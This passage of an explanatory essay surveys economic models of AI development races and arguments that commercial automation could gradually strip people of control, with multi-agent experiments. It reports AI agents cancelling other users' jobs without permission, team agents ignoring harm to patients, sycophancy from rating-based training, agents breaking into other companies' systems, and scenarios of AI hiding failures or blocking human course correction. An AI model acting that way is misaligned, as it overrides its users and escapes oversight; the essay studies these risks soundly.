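Limits on compute have mixed effects in this model. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. But when there are few firms, they use enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk of catastrophe, so a limit could do harm. When there are many firms, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous.

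### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or later. Either system may be unsafe. Deploying a system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one in the second period, but it pays for only part of the harm done in the meantime. A firm that waits can run a private test, which may be wrong. The firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market.

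When private tests are accurate, the two firms would often earn more in total if both waited. Each may still deploy immediately to avoid losing customers. This race to the bottom is more likely when the two systems are similar, as systems built by similar methods tend to be. A head start helps a firm most when its rival's system is also safe, since a rival with an unsafe system would have to withdraw it anyway. If the systems are similar and one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm has more to gain by deploying early.

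Similarity can also have the opposite effect. If private tests are poor and the systems are nearly identical, a firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each firm would prefer the other to go first, and sometimes neither deploys in the first period, although both would gain if they did. For a given first-mover advantage, firms tend to rush when the chance of an unsafe system is low and wait for each other when it is higher. When it is higher still, both wait for their private test results before deploying, as they would if they decided together.

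Choi and colleagues suggest holding firms liable for more of the harm and reducing the advantage of going first. Sometimes, as in the second game above, both rushing and waiting are stable, and firms rush only because they fear missing out. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may be necessary in those cases.

The option to withdraw a bad product fits OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company replaced within days, but it fits much less well with agents that have already broken into another company's systems.

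### A race of 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how long the race would last. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest is used to serve customers. A disaster at any one developer destroys the value of all three, and a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

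Slowing down helps in this model because safety researchers keep learning. A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more knowledge of how to control it, though it also spends longer at that level. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down.

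When the developers race, each puts half its compute into capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the time to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance would still be 47%.

#### The contest and the shared hazard

Two forces push the developers to race. First, finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. Second, each developer gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals.

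Gan combines the two into a hurdle, which is the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a developer will accept it:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income. The sensitivity *κ* is how much finishing early affects who wins, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle falls to *r*, or 0.25% a month, because the developers together count all the danger and one of them wins the prize however fast they go.

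The next table removes each force in turn. The 37 months in the third row follow from Gan's formula for finishing dates.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (a race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Shared hazard only (speed does not affect the prize) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only (each developer counts all the danger it adds) | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
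| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the extra risk from racing that the contest explains depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the shared hazard first. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between the race and the common rule, or 91%. Removing the shared hazard first lowers the risk to 33%, which leaves the contest to explain only 39% of the gap. The figures differ because the two forces multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

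The contest accounts for about 65% of the gap, averaged over the two orders. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, its average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. In that case, better liability rules might do more good than a smaller prize for coming first.

#### One cautious developer, and open publication

If one developer alone cuts the share of its compute spent on research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary promise by all three to respect the limit would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

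Open publication would work much better in the ideal case, where every developer published its capability findings at once. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all three, so each would bear all the danger its own work added. Self-interest alone would then lead the developers to slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

In practice, developers usually publish late and leave out their most valuable results, so they keep part of their head start. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also read the findings. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more limited exchange between two competitors. The leader shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, neither gains by breaking the pact.

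#### The White House accord

Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because its controls and audits leave each developer free to choose its own speed. The audits could still make the race safer by getting developers to do more safety work. If every developer raised safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the developers would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. With safety work at 25% and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

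The shares in this calculation add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for customers. A real developer could not do that for long, because it needs the revenue. In Gan's model, a developer loses nothing by doing so, because only the value left at the end of the takeoff period counts. A heavy safety requirement might therefore restrain real developers more than these figures suggest. The model also leaves out the quality of audits, and a good audit might stop a dangerous AI model that a larger safety budget would not.

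#### What the numbers depend on

Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing developers use half their compute for research, and chooses the value of *κ* that makes them do so. The 69 months follows from these assumptions and applies only to a world that matches them.

No value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race when takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although the surveys did not ask specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

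The common rule also depends on compute doubling every six months, however slowly the developers go. After 69 months, each developer would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, so it could finish with only 0.06% of it on capability research. Investors probably wouldn't pay for so many chips if models hardly improved. The direction of Gan's results is more believable than their size. When he doubles the length of the race to 36 months, a common rule still lengthens it, to 84 months.

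### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round also paid them 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units,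 worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Everyone who finished also received £2 for about 20 minutes' work.

Unsafe choices exposed only the winner, or players who tied, to the risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe. For a player who chose unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

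People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the researchers had registered a prediction in advance that the 90% group would be more careful. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual results, was −0.03, and magnitudes below 0.2 usually count as negligible. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

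One possible reason for this is that the rules greatly rewarded small departures from caution, although constant racing was ruinous. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. Against a rival who always chose safe, a player who chose unsafe once would win outright, with only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group, and could expect about 99 units. Two players who always chose unsafe in that group would expect about 7.

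People in the 10% group chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups (*d* = 0.34 and 0.32). But the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had done so, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Lasting differences between pairs may explain part of this gap. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move when the participant's own previous move had been safe, and chance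 could explain that result (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step by which a participant trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out participants' first moves (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the participant had chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect reversed, and participants who were ahead took slightly more risks.

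Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not compare people who were competing with people who were not. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so in Gan's terms the game had a contest but no shared hazard. The experiment is good evidence that people will take risks to win £2 and some evidence that they copy each other, but an executive, unlike the participants, must answer to a board and might harm outsiders.

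### Why the models disagree

The models differ most clearly on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two is the worst number of rivals and that adding more reduces recklessness. In a model he co-wrote a year later, more firms make catastrophe more likely.

In Polborn's earlier model, developers choose how many restrictions to put on a technology. The chance of disaster depends only on the developer that chooses the fewest, so adding equally careful developers does not increase the danger. The gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This is 0.25 with two developers, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five. With more developers, a small improvement is less likely to change who wins, but a disaster is just as harmful.

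His formula has this result only if winning is worth less to a developer than a disaster would cost it. If winning is worth more, a third rival makes matters worse. The other models reach their answers by different routes:

| Model | Effect of more developers | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more danger | Each team is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by gambling |
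| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More danger | The same resources belong to more firms, which use more of them for speed |
| Gan | More danger in the cases he calculates | Each developer counts a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to beat |
| Polborn | Less danger beyond two, if disaster costs more than winning is worth | Only the least careful developer affects the risk |

Armstrong and colleagues find one exception, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Gan's result also depends on how he counts danger. If every additional developer adds a fixed amount of danger, each may race less hard as more join, though the total risk still rises in his examples.

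A merger between two leading developers would therefore be safer in most of these models, but might not be in Polborn's. The difference depends on whether a new developer adds danger of its own. If several companies can each lose control of their agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, a new developer probably does add danger, which counts against Polborn's assumption that it doesn't. His model better describes a single hidden limit that the boldest developer would cross first.

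The two models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals increases the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms hold back. In the older model, teams choose their precautions once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much risk to take. In the newer one, firms can respond when a rival cheats, and transparency lets them respond sooner. Emery-Xu takes a middle position in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finding that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost decides the contest. Learning a rival's strength can discourage a developer from competing as hard, or it can reveal a close race and lead both sides to cut safety drastically.

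A third disagreement is about what happens when one developer slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business. Polborn is the most pessimistic, because in his model every developer ends up exactly as reckless as the one that most wants to win. Similarly, one careless company can undo promises that depend on what rivals do.

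In nearly all the models, a race is more dangerous when a small lead decides who wins. Halving *κ* in Gan's model lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. In Polborn's model, developers drop every restriction when the contest is decisive enough, even if they care far more about avoiding disaster than about winning.

Evidence from products suggests that leads have not been very decisive so far. OpenAI's GPT-5 stayed ahead for about three months, and user data seem to add little to a large company's advantage. But if automated research lets a leader pull steadily further ahead, a small lead will become more valuable, and companies will face more pressure to sacrifice safety for it.

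## How separate commercial choices could add up to a loss of human control

Economists' models of racing describe companies that knowingly take risks to win. Separate commercial choices can also harm the public when no company takes such risks or breaks a rule. Researchers have measured this kind of harm at German petrol stations.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Software that uses AI to set petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined its effect on stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. German stations must report every price change in real time, so they could follow every station from 2016 to 2018.

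The price records did not show which stations had bought the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain that they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017.

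Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for example because they had better managers. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but its decision should not depend on conditions at any one of them. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and the effect depended on local competition:

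| Stations in the local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher |

Stations without rivals did not gain, though they should have if the software had merely predicted demand better. In an earlier draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that in markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The software had apparently learned that undercutting rivals was unprofitable.

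Suppose two fuel stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €500 a day. One cuts its price by 2 cents and draws 2,000 litres a day of sales from the other. Until the rival reacts, the cheaper station earns 7,000 × 8 cents, or €560 a day. Once the rival matches the cut, each sells 5,000 litres at 8 cents and earns €400 a day. The cut may be worthwhile if the rival takes a week to react, but it only loses money if the rival reacts within minutes.

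Drivers paid more, although nobody had decided that they should. Each station could arrive at higher prices alone, by watching its rival's public prices. Competition law in most countries targets communication between competitors, so buying the pricing software was legal, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any company behaved anticompetitively.

The economists inferred adoption instead of observing it, and they could not tell whether rivals used the same program. The effect also did not appear in Sweden, where only a handful of stations used AI pricing between 2021 and 2023 and their margins were somewhat lower on average. German drivers lost money, but they did not lose power, since their government could still regulate the software.

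### Optimising what people can measure

The argument that commercial choices could cost people control of society has five premises:

1. Organisations pursue what they can measure, and AI makes them better at it.
2. Competition rewards companies that let AI make decisions.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, money and cooperation.
4. AI weakens that need in the economy, culture and government at once, so none of them can easily correct the others.
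5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the changes.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting "what we can measure", while goals that are hard to measure would fall behind. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to make people safe, or to win votes than to help voters understand an issue. Christiano thought an AI catastrophe would probably come about this way, not through a malicious system suddenly seizing power.

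Even without AI, pursuing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. In American cities, Compstat, a system that judges police commanders by crime figures, was associated with at least 3,500 extra minor arrests per city each year and substantial manipulation of the figures, but not with a fall in serious crime. Training ChatGPT on users' ratings encouraged flattery, a small example of the same problem in AI. People noticed both problems because they could compare the measure with what they wanted. That comparison gets harder as AI takes on work that people understand less well.

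In the comments under his post, Christiano (2019) imagined AI systems that learn to produce results that look acceptable to people on video. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and people would be unable to understand the facts that revealed the problem. He was describing how efforts to make AI safe might fail, but he thought it more likely that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

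### Companies that run without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates the second premise with a story. Several companies sell software that advises managers. The software works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and firms that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another, because they close deals faster than companies run by people. Critch calls this network the "production web".

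The web sells people so many cheap goods that it is hard to make a legal case that the companies do harm. Their boards become unsure whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and air that people need but machines do not.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid being left behind, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can take the lead and the rest keep going if one person wanders off. Shutting down one company would therefore change little, because competitive pressure would lead another to take its place. He recommends reducing that pressure as well as making each AI system safe.

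If every company's AI truly served its shareholders, the story leaves unclear why they would let it destroy the air they breathe. Critch's answer depends on the claim that AI systems can each serve their own users well and still leave all the users worse off, just as fishermen can deplete a fishery that they all want to preserve.

### One company's path from advice to decisions

An imaginary food wholesaler illustrates why a company might give up control step by step. It places 1,000 orders a day. AI suggests each order, and an employee spends six minutes checking it, at a cost of €4. A bad order costs the company €200, and employees catch half of the bad ones. If a share *e* of the suggestions is bad, checking an order saves an average of 0.5 × €200 × *e*.

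When 10% of the suggestions are bad, checking saves €10 an order and is well worth €4. When a better model cuts the share to 2%, checking saves only €2. The company then makes an extra €2,000 a day by stopping the checks, and a competitor that has already stopped can charge less. Later steps pay for similar reasons:

| Step | Why it pays | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests orders | Better forecasts | Very little |
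| AI places orders without checks | Lower wage costs | Practice at spotting bad orders |
| AI negotiates with suppliers' AI | Fast buyers get the best prices | The chance to approve a deal first |
| AI chooses suppliers and sets budgets | One system can weigh stock, prices and demand together | Staff who could run the business without it |

The company breaks even on checking the AI's suggestions when 4% of them are bad. Dropping the checks made sense at first, but if the remaining employees then lose practice and catch only a quarter of the bad suggestions, the break-even point rises to 8%. The company would then not bring back the checks even if the AI got worse and 5% of its suggestions were bad, a rate that would have justified checking before.

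The wholesaler also ignores costs to others. Suppose 2% of orders are bad and each bad order costs growers and customers another €300. Checking an order then costs €4 and saves the company, growers and customers €5 in total, but the company counts only the €2 it saves itself.

A manager could still pay to hire new checkers, but going back becomes harder once suppliers, customers and banks have made the same changes and expect answers in seconds. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers, who would be doing almost everything, could stop them from changing course.

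### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to society as a whole. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions that depend on people must keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate.

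A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to help them prosper. It also needs their labour, and it relies on soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, and machines replaced soldiers, many more governments might be in that position.

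Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most ideas, a harmful one could spread without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct one another. If the state taxed automated companies and supported people who lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Automated companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

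People might lose influence while growing richer, and many would then see no reason to object. In the worst case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any AI system plotting to take power.

Institutions also serve people they do not need, which limits the comparison with oil states. Rich democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it already had strong institutions. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that workers and taxpayers still support those institutions, and that nobody has seen how they function when almost no one works.

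People can rely heavily on AI and still keep control, as long as they can replace the systems and revise the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of restoring their influence. The fifth premise therefore needs evidence beyond how quickly companies adopt AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption, when a financial crash or a political backlash could halt it. After an early interruption, people would still know how to do the work, but a late one might cause a collapse.

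### Adoption and labour's share of income

Surveys suggest that AI use is broad but often shallow. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

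These surveys count users but don't record who makes the final decision. An employee who polishes emails with a chatbot counts the same as a wholesaler that no longer checks the orders its AI places. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would test the second premise much better.

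If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of national income should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this share had stayed near 60% of US output for over a century. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 60% figure also includes self-employed people's estimated earnings from their work.

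The fall in labour's share of income fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. The share has been shrinking since about 2000, long before chatbots, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies with relatively few employees. The AI boom can also lower the share without replacing any workers, because chipmakers' profits count as income to capital. If profits rise by 10% and wages by 3%, labour's share falls even though workers earn more.

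Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before full automation. Steady wages would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it hard to test early. Falling pay in occupations where AI can do the whole job, while pay holds up elsewhere, would be a better warning sign.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

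Researchers can test whether AI systems that behave well alone also behave well together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the models had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

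A single agent usually favoured safety more than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. With two older models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in a team.

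In the sepsis task, the main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Team members tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they often treated this as outside their assignment. Across the models, single agents led teams by an average of 24 points, but the lead shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap in the news task.

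Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, let it change any part, and give every agent a written safety specification. The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' actions.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users competed for a shared resource. In one setting, four to 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs on a shared computing budget too small for everyone. When one Claude Opus 5 agent served all the users, it achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each user had a separate Opus 5 agent, the group achieved 30%, even though the agents could message one another.

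Larger groups often did worse because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Episodes where this happened usually had better overall results, so someone who measured only total output could see the aggressive behaviour as success, even though a user might resent it.

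Clear rules solved some of these problems. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents arranged an urgent appointment and rebooked the displaced patient in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. The separate agents succeeded in 95.3% of cases after researchers told them not to put off urgent patients, to use information from other callers and to book before ending a call.

Identical agents can also fail by all making the same choice at once. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services that could together complete eight jobs. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, even though the overall split between the services was nearly the same. With different numbers, the agents spread out instead of crowding into one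 service. Similarly, if many companies rely on the same popular model, they might all buy, sell or cut staff at the same time.

All three experiments support Critch's claim that good individual behaviour does not necessarily produce good results for a group. But the tasks were short, and an experimenter could appoint a leader or impose a rule. No one has that authority over competing companies unless a government provides it.

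### Reasons to expect people to keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is a new kind of power. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and changing how organisations work. The last stage is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into supervising AI, and think companies will have good reason to avoid systems they cannot control.

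The survey figures support them so far, but adoption can be much faster where the work is already digital. Claude, for example, took over writing most of Anthropic's code in little more than a year. Slow adoption also does not change the wholesaler's calculation, though it does give governments more time to respond, which helps only if they use it.

Law is probably the strongest reply to the production web. A company needs courts to enforce its contracts, directors answer to owners, and legislators can tax or break up any firm. Governments can also adapt the law to new problems. Clark and Ershov note that regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets and forbid pricing rules that punish price cuts. This is easier than regulating a manager's intentions, because the rules are in the program's code.

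Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might keep these powers formally while AI drafts the laws, advises the judges and watches for unrest. Much then depends on which jobs governments automate first. A country whose soldiers, police officers and judges are people can still enforce an unpopular decision against a rich company. Keeping people in those jobs would cost far less than keeping them in every job, although a government that feared a more automated rival might not want to keep human soldiers.

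AI may also help people cooperate. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano in 2019, doubted that people could stay only partly in control for long. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to fix problems such as news feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly everything else. AI could also check whether companies or countries were keeping an agreement. The difficulty of checking is one of the main obstacles to slowing down together.

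Paliskara and colleagues' results give this hope some support. When they added an AI leader instructed to put the most valuable jobs first, groups of four and eight users did better than with a single shared agent. But whether cooperation helps people in general depends on who is cooperating. When German petrol stations became better at avoiding price wars, drivers paid more. For AI to protect everyone, people with little money would need systems that serve them as capably as large companies' systems serve those companies.

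### The dispute over inevitability

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They point out that two inventors found the same way to make aluminium in 1886, and that two Americans filed papers for a telephone on the same day. If several people will soon invent whatever is possible, one company's refusal to automate jobs changes little.

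Barnett and colleagues also argue that people can give up a technology only when it has good substitutes or takes a long time to bring benefits. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so several countries built them. Barnett and colleagues put AI in the same group as nuclear weapons. They earn their living from full automation, and they welcome it because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth.

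Simultaneous inventions show that inventions rarely depend on one genius, but they are little help in predicting how widely people will use an invention or under what rules. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. Tools that make workers more productive could come before systems that replace them.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had made a broader case three years earlier. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, and concludes that economic forces are weaker than many believe. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, for example, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a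 year. The cases that Grace and Mechanize's founders cite point in both directions:

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports in the early 1800s | People smuggled the designs abroad |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers paused some experiments in the 1970s and then set guidelines | Research continued under rules |
| Strep A vaccines | The US regulator banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Decades of delay, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year |
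| Strong encryption | The US restricted exports in the 1990s | The policy collapsed within five years |
| Human cloning | Laws and strong social disapproval | Hardly anyone has pursued it |

Delay is clearly possible, as Barnett and colleagues concede. They disagree with Grace mainly about whether it is worth much. A few years could be enough to solve a safety problem, but the vaccine case shows that delay can also lead to many deaths. The example of nuclear weapons supports Mechanize's argument less than its founders suggest, because only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them.

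Restraint tended to last where officials could see and stop the activity, as with a vaccine trial, and to fail where someone could easily carry a copy across a border. Frontier AI has features of both cases, because training needs enormous data centres but a competitor can distil or steal a finished model.

Grace also argues that nobody has an economic reason to build a machine that would destroy its owner. If companies recognise the danger, this is a good argument against the idea that they must build uncontrollable AI. It does not apply to the wholesaler, which profits from every step it takes. A regulator also has no single act to forbid when millions of companies each stop checking a few decisions. But a law could require a person to approve certain decisions, such as large purchases or dismissals. Domestic competitors would all bear the same cost, so none would lose business to another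 by obeying, though foreign companies without such a rule could still undercut them.
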